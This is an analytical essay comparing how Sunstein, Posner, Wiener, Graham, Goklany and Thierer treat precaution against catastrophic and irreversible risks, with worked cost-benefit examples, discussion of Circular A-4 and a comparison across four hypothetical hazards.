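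NASA first tested asteroid deflection in 2022, with its DART spacecraft. The same technology could in principle steer an asteroid towards the Earth, a possibility sometimes called "Ivan's Hammer" during the Cold War. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that this isn't a serious concern at present. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, Wiener and Hamilton want new institutions to assess collision threats and oversee the use of deflection technology. They also warn against ignoring possible "wonders", very large benefits that people may misjudge just as they misjudge catastrophes. Wonders are close to what Sunstein calls miracles.

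Wiener's preferred remedy is a "risk-superior" move, which reduces several risks at once. For example, putting children in the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the passenger reduced the danger airbags posed to children while still protecting adults. The alternative was to weigh the adults saved against the children killed. Slides from the National Academies give two more examples, hand washing in medicine and climate policy that covers several greenhouse gases. A policy limited to carbon dioxide might encourage a switch to natural gas, which can leak methane.

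Risk-superior measures are desirable when they exist, but people still have to weigh risks when none can be found. The airbag example also depended on experience, because the deaths of children revealed the problem. If a precaution's side effect could end civilization, its designers would have to find the safer alternative before anything went wrong. Better asteroid detection may be a risk-superior measure, since it helps people avoid both a collision and an unnecessary mission.

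### When small accidents come first

Few hazards fit neatly into Wiener's distinction between those that give warnings and those that don't. The 2013 asteroid explosion over Chelyabinsk, in Russia, injured about 1,500 people and did $33 million of damage. In 1908 another flattened some 80 million trees around Tunguska, in Siberia. The asteroid that struck Chicxulub, in Mexico, about 66 million years ago wiped out roughly three-quarters of all species. The smaller events show that asteroids do hit the Earth and help researchers understand the damage they cause, but they provide no practice in surviving a strike like Chicxulub.

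People can learn about a catastrophe from a near miss that causes no harm. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American nuclear attack and recommended launching missiles, but President Boris Yeltsin overruled them. The incident showed one specific way a nuclear war could start, so governments could work on preventing a war from starting that way.

But people do not always notice the warning. In the 2008 conference abstracts, the virologist John Oxford said that people had ignored small influenza outbreaks in 1916 that were early signs of the 1918 pandemic. An event that looks like a warning afterwards may have seemed ordinary at the time. To rely on warnings, regulators need to decide beforehand what they will monitor and how they will respond if they see it.

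A string of small accidents may also reassure people when it should worry them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research in which people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the largest they needed to worry about. That assumption is dangerous for catastrophes. The worst can be far larger than the rest, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) point out in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*.

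Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people may take excessive precautions when they can easily recall an example of a danger. A government might therefore spend heavily to prevent a repeat of a minor accident but still do nothing about a version that could kill everyone.

A small accident weakens Wiener's case for early precaution only if it has the same cause as the feared catastrophe and people can recognize the connection in time to act. These conditions are easier to meet for a new strain of influenza than for a particle that would destroy the Earth the first time it appeared.

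Wiener and Rowell (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, recommend adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, with additional planning for extreme risks. They say regulators should specify the extreme outcomes and use scenarios to help people imagine them before they occur. This could counter the unavailability heuristic, but regulators would still have to judge in advance which technologies might fail without warning. Years of safe operation would not help them judge, because in the example above, the technology that causes harm only once also has a perfect record for its first decade.

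## Graham: precaution decided case by case

John Graham ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major federal regulations, from 2001 to 2006. Between December 2002 and October 2004 he gave five speeches on precaution, and none of them contains a catastrophe exception. In *Regulatory Health Protection* (2002), he called himself "a strong advocate of the formal tools of regulatory analysis", and he wanted officials to use those tools on every hazard, however severe. So whether he allows extra precaution against a catastrophe depends on how those tools handle catastrophes.

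### Why he rejected a universal principle

Graham did not object to precaution itself. In *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation* (2002), he borrowed a dictionary definition, "care taken beforehand", and took it to include acting before science has settled the main questions about a hazard. He agreed that earlier action on tobacco, lead and asbestos could have prevented a great deal of disease.

Graham objected to a single principle for all hazards, and gave five reasons in *Risk and Precaution* (2004). First, there was no agreed principle to adopt. The philosopher Per Sandin had found 19 versions, which differed on crucial details such as how much evidence they required. Second, economics and decision theory already covered sensible precaution, through option value and methods for working out what new information is worth. Third, a strict principle would hold back technology. Fourth, the principle's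 supporters had not explained how to treat the risks that precautions create, a problem he and Wiener had studied in *Risk versus Risk*. Fifth, governments could use the principle to disguise protectionism, as he thought the European Union had done with its ban on hormone-treated beef.

Graham also doubted that early warnings usually prove right. The Food and Drug Administration tried to ban saccharin after huge doses gave rodents bladder cancer, but later studies found no increased risk in people. A $50 million research programme found no consistent support for a link between power lines and cancer. These cases show that a warning can be wrong, but they don't settle how much to spend responding to an uncertain one. As Wiener argued, responding to false alarms can be worthwhile if heeding a true one prevents a large enough loss.

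Four of the speeches, including *Information Quality and Precaution* (2004), contain the same thought experiment. Graham asked his audience to imagine that in 1850 a government had banned every innovation until its makers proved it safe, and to consider what would have happened to electricity, the internal combustion engine and the Internet. He argued that innovation works by trial, error and refinement, and that such a rule could disrupt this process.

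This is a good argument against the strong version of the precautionary principle, but a much weaker one against Wiener's case for early precaution, which concerns hazards that cannot be managed by trial and error.

### What he said about the worst harms

The word "catastrophe" appears only once in the five speeches, when Graham recalls that scholars in the 1970s wrongly predicted a "Malthusian global catastrophe", in which population would outrun resources. Failed predictions are some reason to doubt the next one, but a weaker reason when the next one is of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Graham mentions severity in *The Perils of the Precautionary Principle* (2003), but only as one of the points on which versions of the principle differ. He does not discuss irreversible harm in any of the speeches, although the idea of option value depends on it.

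Graham came closest to stating a condition for strong measures in *Risk Management in a Complex World* (2004), a speech at Duke University. He accepted that bans and binding rules are "sometimes appropriate", and that regulators may in some cases combine an interim restriction with further research. He thought research itself might be the most promising precaution against many hazards that scientists were only beginning to understand. He did not say how many people a hazard must threaten, or whether the harm must be permanent, before a ban is justified.

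In the same speech, Graham said precaution should protect economic well-being and quality of life, both for people alive today and for future generations. That goal is broad enough to include preventing human extinction, but it also allows officials to count slower economic growth as a harm. Graham said that "prosperity is healthier and greener than poverty".

He was more definite about evidence. He wanted a scientific evaluation first, followed where feasible by a formal analysis of the alternatives. Graham warned that extreme precaution would divert effort from "known or plausible hazards to speculative and ill-founded ones". This amounts to a plausibility threshold, though he did not say how plausible a hazard must be. His example of evidence that regulators should take seriously was the link between fine particles in the air and deaths, which independent studies had confirmed. Evidence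 for a catastrophe that has never happened can hardly meet that standard, although scientists can sometimes test parts of the mechanism that would cause it.

Graham also wanted officials to check how much caution the scientists had already built into their estimates. Suppose analysts think the chance of an accident is about 1 in 10,000 but report 1 in 1,000 to be safe. A regulator who then adds more caution because the accident would be catastrophic has allowed for the same uncertainty twice. A regulator could make this mistake with the physicists' upper bounds on the danger from the Brookhaven collider.

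Graham said he would not endorse a universal principle unless somebody defined it and showed that it had distinct advantages over the American approach to managing risk. He had delivered the speeches as a government official, but in *Risk and Precaution* (2004), a shortened version of one of them published in The Globalist, he presented these conditions as his own view. Sunstein defines his exception fairly clearly, at least for catastrophes. Whether it has an advantage depends on how well ordinary analysis works for catastrophes.

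### Circular A-4

In September 2003, Graham's office issued Circular A-4, its guidance on the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that federal agencies must do for major regulations. The circular's requirements depend on how much an agency knows.

An agency that can estimate probabilities should report the range of possible outcomes and their expected value. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, it must formally analyze the probabilities. Worst-case estimates alone are not enough, because they overstate the expected benefits of regulation. If the uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities, the agency can present several scenarios, along with any evidence about which is most credible. It should also describe important effects it cannot quantify and work out how large they would have to be to change the result.

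The agency can also consider waiting for more data before it decides. It must weigh the value of the new information against the expense of getting it and any harm to health, safety or the environment in the meantime. If it decides to regulate at once, it should explain why further research is not worth the delay. Under the circular, the case for more research is especially strong when a regulation would require irreversible or large upfront investments.

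This makes irreversibility mainly a reason to wait, whereas Sunstein also treats it as a reason to act. An agency can still count permanent harm as a drawback of delay, but the 2003 text gives it no special emphasis.

The Biden administration issued a new version of Circular A-4 in November 2023, which *Guidance Is Not Enough* describes as the first update in 20 years. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) quoted a passage stating that delay may be especially costly when a regulation protects against irreversible harm. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final version also recommended counting effects on the whole world and set a default discount rate of 2%. Agencies had previously used 3% and 7%. A lower rate gives much more weight to distant catastrophes. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now has a present value of $138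 billion at 2%, $52 billion at 3% and about $1.2 billion at 7%.

President Trump repealed the new version in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text. That text was still in force in March 2026, when Graham and Paul Noe, his former counsellor at the White House, described the change in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*. They expect future administrations to require more than one discount rate again, though not necessarily 3% and 7%, and to make more use of rates that decline over time, which would give distant losses more weight.

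The restored circular does not apply to every decision. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* reports that an October 2025 memo dropped the requirement for analysis when agencies repeal rules they consider plainly unlawful. An agency could therefore remove a protection against a catastrophe on legal grounds without estimating what the protection was worth. Cato adds that, for new rules, the administration has effectively stopped comparing benefits with costs and now compares only costs with cost savings.

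### How an agency would treat an unlikely catastrophe

Suppose an agency following the 2003 circular is considering stricter safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The rules would cost $1.5 billion a year and halve the chance of an accident that would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, that accident would cause a loss of $10 trillion.

If the annual probability of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Halving that probability is worth $5 billion a year, so the rules are clearly worthwhile. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, halving it is worth only $500 million a year, and the rules cost too much. Graham's approach can therefore support expensive precautions without an exception for catastrophe, and the circular does not tell agencies to add a catastrophe premium.

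If the agency knows only that the probability lies between those two figures, it can calculate the *break-even reduction*, the cut in the catastrophe's probability at which the benefit of a precaution equals its cost. Dividing $1.5 billion by $10 trillion gives 1.5 in 10,000 a year. Since the rules would halve the risk, they are worthwhile if the current probability is above 3 in 10,000 a year. This resembles Posner's inverse method, but it applies to one measure instead of everything the government spends on the problem.

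The agency could also pay for more research. Suppose a two-year, $20 million study would show whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the agency considers the two equally likely. The table compares the agency's options over ten years, without discounting.

| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rules for all ten years, without a study | $12.5 billion |
| Do the study first, then adopt the rules if the risk is high | about $14 billion |
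| Adopt the rules now, do the study, and drop them after two years if the risk is low | about $16.5 billion |

Waiting for the study is better than committing to the rules for ten years, because there is an even chance that they will waste money. Keeping the rules in place during the study is better still, because going without them for two years would save $3 billion but give up protection worth $5.5 billion. This is the mixture of interim restriction and research that Graham mentioned at Duke. It works here because the laboratories stop paying when the rules end. If they had to rebuild at the start, dropping the rules later would save little.

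If nobody can assign a probability, the agency can only set out the scenarios and the break-even figure. Sunstein, who later held Graham's job, would consider maximin at this point. The circular gives no rule for choosing, so officials must use their judgement. They can still decide if they are confident that the risk is well above 3 in 10,000, but not if they have no idea of the odds.

### Harms that nobody has quantified

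Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls unknown probabilities a "major blind spot" of cost-benefit analysis and criticizes the guidance since 2003 as vague. Officials may overlook what they can't quantify, and rare catastrophes are among the hardest harms to quantify.

There is some evidence of this. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) found that some of the models behind the government's estimates of climate damage left out extreme outcomes, and that no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of reducing the risk from pandemics, bioterrorism or hostile artificial intelligence. Agencies often fail to quantify more ordinary effects too. Graham and Noe cite a survey by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013, only two of which had fully quantified costs and benefits.

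Even when analysts have some probabilities, they may know too little about the most extreme outcomes. Phillips-Robins gives the example of how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the chance of warming between two and five degrees at 90%, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. Warming above six degrees is very unlikely if the probabilities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, but the chance of more than ten degrees could be above 1% if the distribution has a fat tail. An analyst who chose the wrong distribution could badly underestimate the expected damage.

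Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has to avoid the danger. Phillips-Robins replies that extinction limits how much people can lose. But the analyst then has to decide how bad extinction would be, and the result may depend heavily on that choice.

Graham can answer that much of the neglect comes from agencies doing analysis badly, since the circular already requires them to discuss important effects they cannot quantify. Graham and Noe think that agencies do too little analysis and that much of it is poor. Some analysts want agencies to stop weighing costs against benefits in climate policy, because official damage estimates leave out catastrophic tipping points, and to look instead for the cheapest way to reach a given target. Graham and Noe suggest doing both kinds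 of analysis. Decisions would then not rest on an incomplete damage estimate alone, but officials would still have to judge how much the missing catastrophes should count.

Phillips-Robins supports much of Graham's position, despite his evidence of neglect. He rejects the precautionary principle partly because, like Milton Friedman, he thinks officials judge the odds whenever they make a decision. He would start with cost-benefit analysis but also require a convincing case in words, especially when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He thinks a claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the calculation. That is a good reason to check large estimates, though officials who dismissed them all would miss the real catastrophes.

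Graham's answer is less convincing for dangers that no agency is working on. Circular A-4 applies once an agency is preparing a regulation, so it does little about catastrophes that officials never consider. Graham's office could urge agencies to act, as it did with trans fat labels, but heart disease was already killing many people. Phillips-Robins proposed adding guidance on catastrophes to the circular and requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their fields, estimating how likely they are and proposing ways to reduce them. Graham could accept the reports without adopting a precautionary principle, since he already counted research as a precaution.

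## Goklany and Thierer: exceptions with further conditions

Graham never said which features of a hazard would justify a ban. Indur Goklany and Adam Thierer, who both expect technology and economic growth to solve most problems, each published a list of such features. Unlike Sunstein, Posner and Wiener, they both include the condition that the harm should come soon. Goklany uses his list to rank threats, while Thierer uses his to decide when a government may restrict a new technology in advance.

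### Goklany's six criteria

Goklany accepts the precautionary principle, even in its Wingspread version, but thinks environmentalists apply it to only one side of a decision. In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Genetically Modified Crops* (2000), he argues, much as Sunstein does, that the principle gives no guidance when both courses carry uncertain harms. He therefore adds six criteria for ranking threats:

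- Public health: threats to people come before threats to the environment, and a danger of death to any human being outweighs a similar danger to other species.
- Immediacy: all else being equal, sooner threats come before later ones.
- Uncertainty: if the consequences are equivalent, more probable threats come first.
- Expectation value: if two threats are equally certain, the one with the larger expected harm comes first.
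- Adaptation: a threat counts for less if people have the technology to cope with it.
- Irreversibility: permanent or persistent outcomes get higher priority.

Goklany gives two reasons for the immediacy criterion. People tend to discount lives lost in the distant future, and a later death leaves more time to find a way of preventing it. An American with HIV who survived 1995, for example, had a better chance by 2000 of living a normal lifespan, because medicine had advanced. The second reason is a good one when researchers can look for a remedy while the danger approaches, but a poor one when people have to act long before the harm appears.

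Goklany's ranking sets no threshold of severity and gives catastrophes no extra weight for being catastrophes, so strictly speaking he has no separate exception for them. A catastrophe ranks high because it would kill many people, might be permanent and would leave few ways to adapt, and it can rank first even if it is distant.

Goklany does not say how much weight each criterion should get. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 10,000 people a year for the next 50 years, and another has a 1% chance of killing a billion people 50 years from now. The first is sooner and more certain, but its expected toll is 500,000 deaths, compared with 10 million for the second. Immediacy counts only when all else is equal, probability only when the consequences are equivalent, and expected harm only when the threats are equally certain. Read literally, none of these three criteria applies here or in most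 hard choices, because the threats differ in too many ways.

### Genetically modified crops

Goklany's main example avoids this difficulty, at least for human health, because several criteria favour the same side. About 825 million people were undernourished in the mid-1990s, and malnutrition caused 6.6 million deaths a year among children under five. Goklany expected genetically modified crops to raise yields and improve nutrition, as with "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A. He considered harm from eating the inserted genes speculative. Allergic reactions were a more realistic danger, but food allergies of every kind killed only 135 Americans a year, and developers could test new crops for allergens. One company had already found that its unreleased soybean with a Brazil nut gene could cause allergies.

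Goklany concludes that the crops' health benefits are larger and more certain than their health risks, and that people can adapt to the risks. A ban would therefore be the less precautionary choice. The comparison somewhat favors the crops, because a ban would cause only the deaths that the crops could prevent and conventional farming could not, and Goklany doesn't estimate that number. But even if the crops prevented only 5% of the child deaths, they would save 330,000 lives a year, far more than would be lost to any known health risk from the crops.

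The environmental case depends more on assumptions. Farmers used about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland in 1997. Goklany estimates that they would need another 325 million by 2050 if productivity grew by 1% a year, but could give up 98 million if it grew by 1.5%. The difference is roughly the area of the European Union. He assumes biotechnology could supply the extra half a percentage point, which is plausible, but a sceptic would dispute it.

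Modified genes could spread irreversibly among wild plants, which seems to favour a ban, but Goklany replies that clearing more land to make up for lower yields may be at least as irreversible, particularly if species die out. He also recommends engineering crops to produce sterile seeds, which would make it harder for genes to spread, although farmers could not save the seeds for replanting. His reply is good if escaped genes would do limited damage, but it would be much weaker against a small chance of something far worse than lost habitat, and his criteria include no way to weigh such a chance.

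Goklany's book *The Precautionary Principle* (2001) applies a similar ranking to genetically modified crops, the pesticide DDT and global warming. Michael Mallinger, who reviewed it for the Independent Institute, reports that Goklany expected other health and environmental problems to outweigh climate change for several decades. Drastic emissions cuts would make energy less affordable in poor countries, and Goklany thought economic growth helped a society withstand all kinds of adversity.

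Immediacy matters much more for warming than for the crops. A comparison over several decades leaves out later effects, including the permanent damage that worried Sunstein. Someone who gave more weight to irreversibility could use the same six criteria to support larger emissions cuts.

### Thierer's conditions

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Thierer reverses the Wingspread statement by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology in advance. They must make a compelling case that the technology would do serious harm, and support it with a rigorous benefit-cost analysis. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he also opposes a precautionary default for artificial intelligence.

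Readers of the book's first edition, published in 2014, mostly wanted to know when precaution does make sense, so Thierer added a section to answer them. He would consider precaution when the possible harm is too catastrophic to let trial and error continue. He describes such harm as "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", and a table in the book adds a fifth condition, high probability. The examples in the last column of the table below are invented.

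| Precaution might make sense for harm that is | It generally doesn't for harm that is | A harm that would fail the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable | A one-in-a-million explosion |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) | Unease about being filmed |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline | A cancer that takes 40 years to develop |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable | A loss that insurance can make good |
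| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial | A bruise from a toy drone |

Thierer doesn't settle whether a harm must meet all five conditions. He lists the four conditions in his text without an "and" or an "or", and a few pages later he refers to outcomes that are "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic". One condition alone can hardly be enough, because every death is irreversible, so almost any dangerous product would qualify. He also wants to confine the exception to the most unambiguous worst cases "that meet those criteria", which suggests the conditions apply together.

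But his own examples don't fit that reading. He accepts that governments should restrict possession of uranium and bazookas. A bazooka kills too few people to be catastrophic in Sunstein's sense. Uranium might help someone kill hundreds of thousands, but most people who obtained it could never build a bomb, so the harm is not highly probable. The list makes more sense as a description of the clearest cases, with benefit-cost analysis deciding the rest. Thierer admitted in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, that both his own position and the precautionary principle are hard to pin down.

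He also allows for concerns that are not on the list. He thinks the case for prudence is easier to make for human cloning and genetic enhancement, which raise questions about "what it means to be human". Yet much of the harm from these technologies would be intangible and distant, so it would not meet two of his conditions.

For harms that do qualify, Thierer would accept at least a "light version" of the precautionary principle. Even then, he thinks officials should try alternatives to regulation first and check that any restriction would work at a reasonable cost without creating new dangers.

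Thierer calls his exception an "anti-catastrophe principle", the name Sunstein used in 2005, but the two principles cover very different cases. Sunstein designed his for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Thierer's list requires the harm to be highly probable, which nobody can show in those cases, so a strict reading of the list excludes all of them.

Thierer also requires evidence of harm. He says governments should not restrict a new technology without "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". Past wars supply this evidence for familiar weapons, but for a new technology it usually has to come from using the technology. An unprecedented catastrophe cannot meet this requirement beforehand unless smaller accidents reveal the danger. Yet Thierer makes an exception because some errors are too terrible to learn from.

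### Wildavsky on trial and error

Much of Thierer's argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting harms and preventing them, with resilience, which means coping with harms after they appear and learning from them. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

He had already defended trial and error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that people learn by making mistakes, so a rule against any trial that might go wrong also prevents learning. Early models of a machine are seldom reliable, and later users benefit because earlier users discovered the faults.

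Wildavsky also thought too much prevention could leave society more vulnerable. Officials who try to prove that no harm will occur have to rule out one hypothetical danger after another, which uses up resources they may need for a danger nobody predicted. In a passage quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, he compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake with a slightly weaker one that struck Managua, Nicaragua, the following year and killed far more people. Wealth had already made Los Angeles safer, without the need for a better prediction.

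But in the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wanted society to guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and to rely on resilience only for the others, dealing with them as they occurred. His exception is broader than the one in Thierer's table because the "or" allows an extremely dangerous evil to qualify even if it is unlikely.

He came closest to discussing errors that nobody could survive in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), written with Sanford Weiner. They imagined a society so precarious, or so distrustful of its institutions, that the slightest error might spread and cause a catastrophe. People there would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". The passage describes how a society might come to depend on prevention, and is not a rule for particular technologies. But they concede that trial and error requires the ability to recover, and Wiener based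 his case for precaution on that point.

Wildavsky was much less hopeful that anticipation would succeed. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of the 1988 book, he held that resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, and how to prevent it, and then act on that knowledge. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, also requires knowledge of the harm, its probability and an effective remedy, and calls these demands "often impossibly" large.

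These requirements are reasonable when society could recover well without prevention, but too strict when recovery is impossible. A precaution with only a 10% chance of averting an extinction may still be worth taking, because resilience cannot help after an extinction. Wildavsky's case for resilience also seems weaker for rare disasters in general. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) found resilience and ordinary risk analysis comparably suitable for such threats.

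### False alarms and late warnings

The best argument for strict conditions is that people can imagine a disaster for almost any technology. Wildavsky observed that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, and Wiener has a similar worry about multiplying scenarios. If severity alone could trigger the exception, anyone could block an invention by describing a terrible enough outcome. Thierer adds that established companies exploit fears about new competitors, and that alarming predictions attract readers and research money. Exaggerating how bad an imagined disaster would be is easier than producing evidence that it is likely and close.

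Whether a loose rule is justified depends, as with Wiener's false alarms, on how often the warnings are true. Suppose critics describe a catastrophe for each of 1,000 new technologies, only one of the catastrophes is real, and officials can't tell which. A loose rule would block 999 harmless technologies, some of which might have protected people against other disasters. But if the real catastrophe would kill a billion people, each technology carries an average of a million expected deaths, and blocking them all might be justified. If only one such scenario in a billion were real, the average would be one death per technology, and blocking them all would be absurd.

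High probability is particularly hard to defend as a separate condition. A technology with a 5% chance of killing a billion people within a year would not meet it, although the expected death toll is 50 million. Thierer's preferred tool, benefit-cost analysis, would let the size of the harm make up for its low probability.

A requirement that harm be immediate can exclude even a catastrophe that is certain. For example, a chemical might do its damage 30 years after its release and be impossible to remove from the environment. If regulators treated harm as immediate only when it was within five years, they would wait 25 years before acting. By then, factories would have released 25 years' worth of the chemical, which would cause damage for decades whatever the regulators did.

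Thierer treats an unclear timeline and unproven harm as reasons to let a technology go ahead. In *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, the philosopher Rupert Read argues instead that precaution is decisive when uncertainty or ignorance is unavoidable, especially if one possible outcome is ruin. Read's rule would apply to the slow chemical even if nobody were sure of its effects, but people could also more easily invoke it by inventing a disaster.

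Thierer could meet part of the objection by judging immediacy by the last date on which prevention would still work. The chemical would then count as an immediate threat from its first release, while regulators could still postpone action on a distant harm they had plenty of time to prevent. This would make the condition much less dangerous but easier to abuse, because people could make up a deadline for preventing a catastrophe they had invented.

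## Severity, permanence, probability and knowledge: the four conditions compared

Thierer requires the harm to be immediate, but Sunstein, Posner and Wiener do not. They also differ from him and from each other on four conditions: how severe the harm must be, whether it must be permanent, how likely it must be, and what someone must know about it. In the table, a condition is "required" if the exception does not apply without it, "relevant" if it only affects how much precaution the author would support, and "absent" if it plays no separate part. Sunstein has three rows because his principles have different conditions. Graham and Goklany have no separate exception, so their rows show what they consider when assessing any hazard.

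| Exception | Severity | Permanence | Probability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein, catastrophe premium | Required | Absent | Relevant | Required: someone can estimate the odds |
| Sunstein, irreversible harm | Relevant | Required | Relevant | Required: facts are missing but likely to emerge |
| Sunstein, maximin | Required | Absent | Relevant, as a test of plausibility | Required: nobody can estimate the odds |
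| Posner | Required | Absent | Relevant | Relevant |
| Wiener | Required | Required: nobody could learn from the event | Relevant | Relevant |
| Graham | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Required: the hazard is known or plausible |
| Goklany | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Thierer, read strictly | Required | Required | Required | Required: clear evidence of harm |

### Four hazards

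Applying each rule to the same four hypothetical hazards shows how the rules differ. The first is a pandemic with a 1% chance of killing 30 million people, after which society would recover. The second is an event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The third is a new technology that could cause extinction. Scientists have a credible account of how this could happen, but nobody can assign it a probability. The fourth is the possible permanent loss of a unique forest and the species that live only there, which would kill hardly anyone.

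The pandemic has an expected toll of 300,000 deaths, and the one-in-a-million extinction has an expected toll of 8,000. At the $6 million a life that Sunstein used, eliminating the pandemic risk would be worth $1.8 trillion, and eliminating the extinction risk would be worth $48 billion. The table gives each author's verdict on extra precaution and the condition that decides it.

| | Pandemic | One-in-a-million extinction | Extinction, odds unknown | Lost forest |
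|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | Yes, with a premium (severity) | Yes, with a premium (severity) | Yes, by maximin (knowledge) | Yes, to keep the option open (permanence) |
| Posner | Outside his definition, but worth preventing (severity) | Yes (severity) | Only if the odds seem higher than current spending implies (probability) | No (severity) |
| Wiener | Yes, but a weaker case (permanence) | Yes (permanence) | Yes, but he cannot say how much (knowledge) | No (severity) |
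| Graham | Yes, by ordinary analysis (probability) | Yes, if the estimate is sound (knowledge) | Research first (knowledge) | Only as one cost among others (severity) |
| Goklany | High priority (severity) | Unclear (probability against permanence) | Unclear (knowledge against permanence) | Low priority (severity) |
| Thierer | No (probability) | No (probability) | No (knowledge) | No (severity) |

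Sunstein supports some extra precaution in every case, but justifies it with three different principles. For the forest, he would pay only to postpone an irreversible decision while research continues, which is much less than maximin might require to guard against extinction.

Whether Posner counts the pandemic as a catastrophe depends on which of his definitions one uses. His book excludes even a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, but his Project Syndicate column, *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, lists that pandemic among catastrophic risks. He also allows for losses other than deaths. His 2008 chapter cites the flooding of New Orleans as a disaster whose losses were enormous even apart from the death toll. Losing the forest might therefore concern him if it did enough economic damage, whereas Sunstein's threshold for catastrophe counts only lives.

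Thierer's refusals follow from the strict reading of his list. On that reading, the conditions about probability and evidence exclude both extinction hazards, regardless of their severity or permanence. On the looser reading, he would often agree with Graham.

### Whether extinction is worse than everyone's death

The authors set very different thresholds for severity, and other writers use different ones again. Baum (2009) reports that Bostrom and Ćirković define a global catastrophe as one that causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The number of deaths alone may not define a catastrophe. Viscusi and Zeckhauser do not count the 400,000 American deaths from smoking each year as a catastrophe, because they result from many separate risks, but they would count a natural disaster that killed 400,000 people. This fits Sunstein's argument about social breakdown, since hospitals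 can cope with 400,000 deaths over a year much better than with the same number in a week.

For anyone who multiplies losses by probabilities, whether extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive matters far more than where the threshold falls. If only those deaths count, the expected loss from the pandemic is 37.5 times that from the one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The extinction risk takes priority only if extinction is worse than 300 billion deaths.

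Posner doubles the loss to allow for future generations, which is much too little to change the order. But about 130 million people are born each year, and at that rate another 292 billion would be born within about 2,250 years. Someone who thinks that humanity could easily last that long, and that losing a future life is as bad as a death, should therefore worry more about the extinction risk. Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, takes a similar view in a text published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He says extinction would mean losing "the entire future stream of welfare", which changes how people should weigh even small probabilities.

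Wiener goes further and calls the loss of humanity a difference "in kind". Taken strictly, this would mean that no number of ordinary deaths could outweigh any chance of extinction. A government would have to let the pandemic happen if the money for preventing it could instead remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. Wiener's warning about infinite losses suggests he doesn't want this result, so it makes more sense to read him as giving extinction a very large but finite extra weight.

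In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that counting all future people "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. For the one-in-a-million risk of extinction, a government could spend up to $48 billion without deciding what future generations are worth.

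Beyond that amount, the dispute is mainly ethical, because it depends on whether preventing people from existing is a loss comparable to their deaths. No experiment could answer that, but evidence could show how likely society is to recover from a disaster that killed, say, half of humanity. If society would probably never recover, such a disaster might harm the future almost as much as extinction, and Posner's threshold would be too high even for someone who shared his concern with human survival.

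### Whether permanence is a separate condition

A permanent harm is usually worse than a temporary one simply because it lasts longer. At a 3% discount rate, a loss of $10 billion a year has a present value of about $85 billion if it lasts ten years and $333 billion if it lasts forever. An analyst who uses the larger figure has already counted the permanence, so adding a premium for permanence would count it twice.

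Permanence can still affect the decision in two other ways. Sunstein would preserve the forest for its option value, while Wiener asks whether anyone could learn from losing it. People who lose one forest can protect the next, so Wiener's argument gives no special reason to save this one. Nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it, so his argument applies there even if research would reveal nothing in advance and waiting had no option value.

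*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also uses the word in its title in another sense, to mean that certain losses are unique. This sense belongs under severity because uniqueness affects how bad it would be to lose a forest, but not whether people will learn anything by waiting.

Thierer's condition is either too broad or too narrow, depending on what counts as irreversible. It covers almost every serious hazard if any death counts. If only a loss from which society cannot recover counts, it excludes the pandemic, even if the pandemic were 90% likely, yet 30 million deaths are far too many to accept for the sake of learning by trial and error. Permanence therefore works better as one consideration among several than as a requirement.

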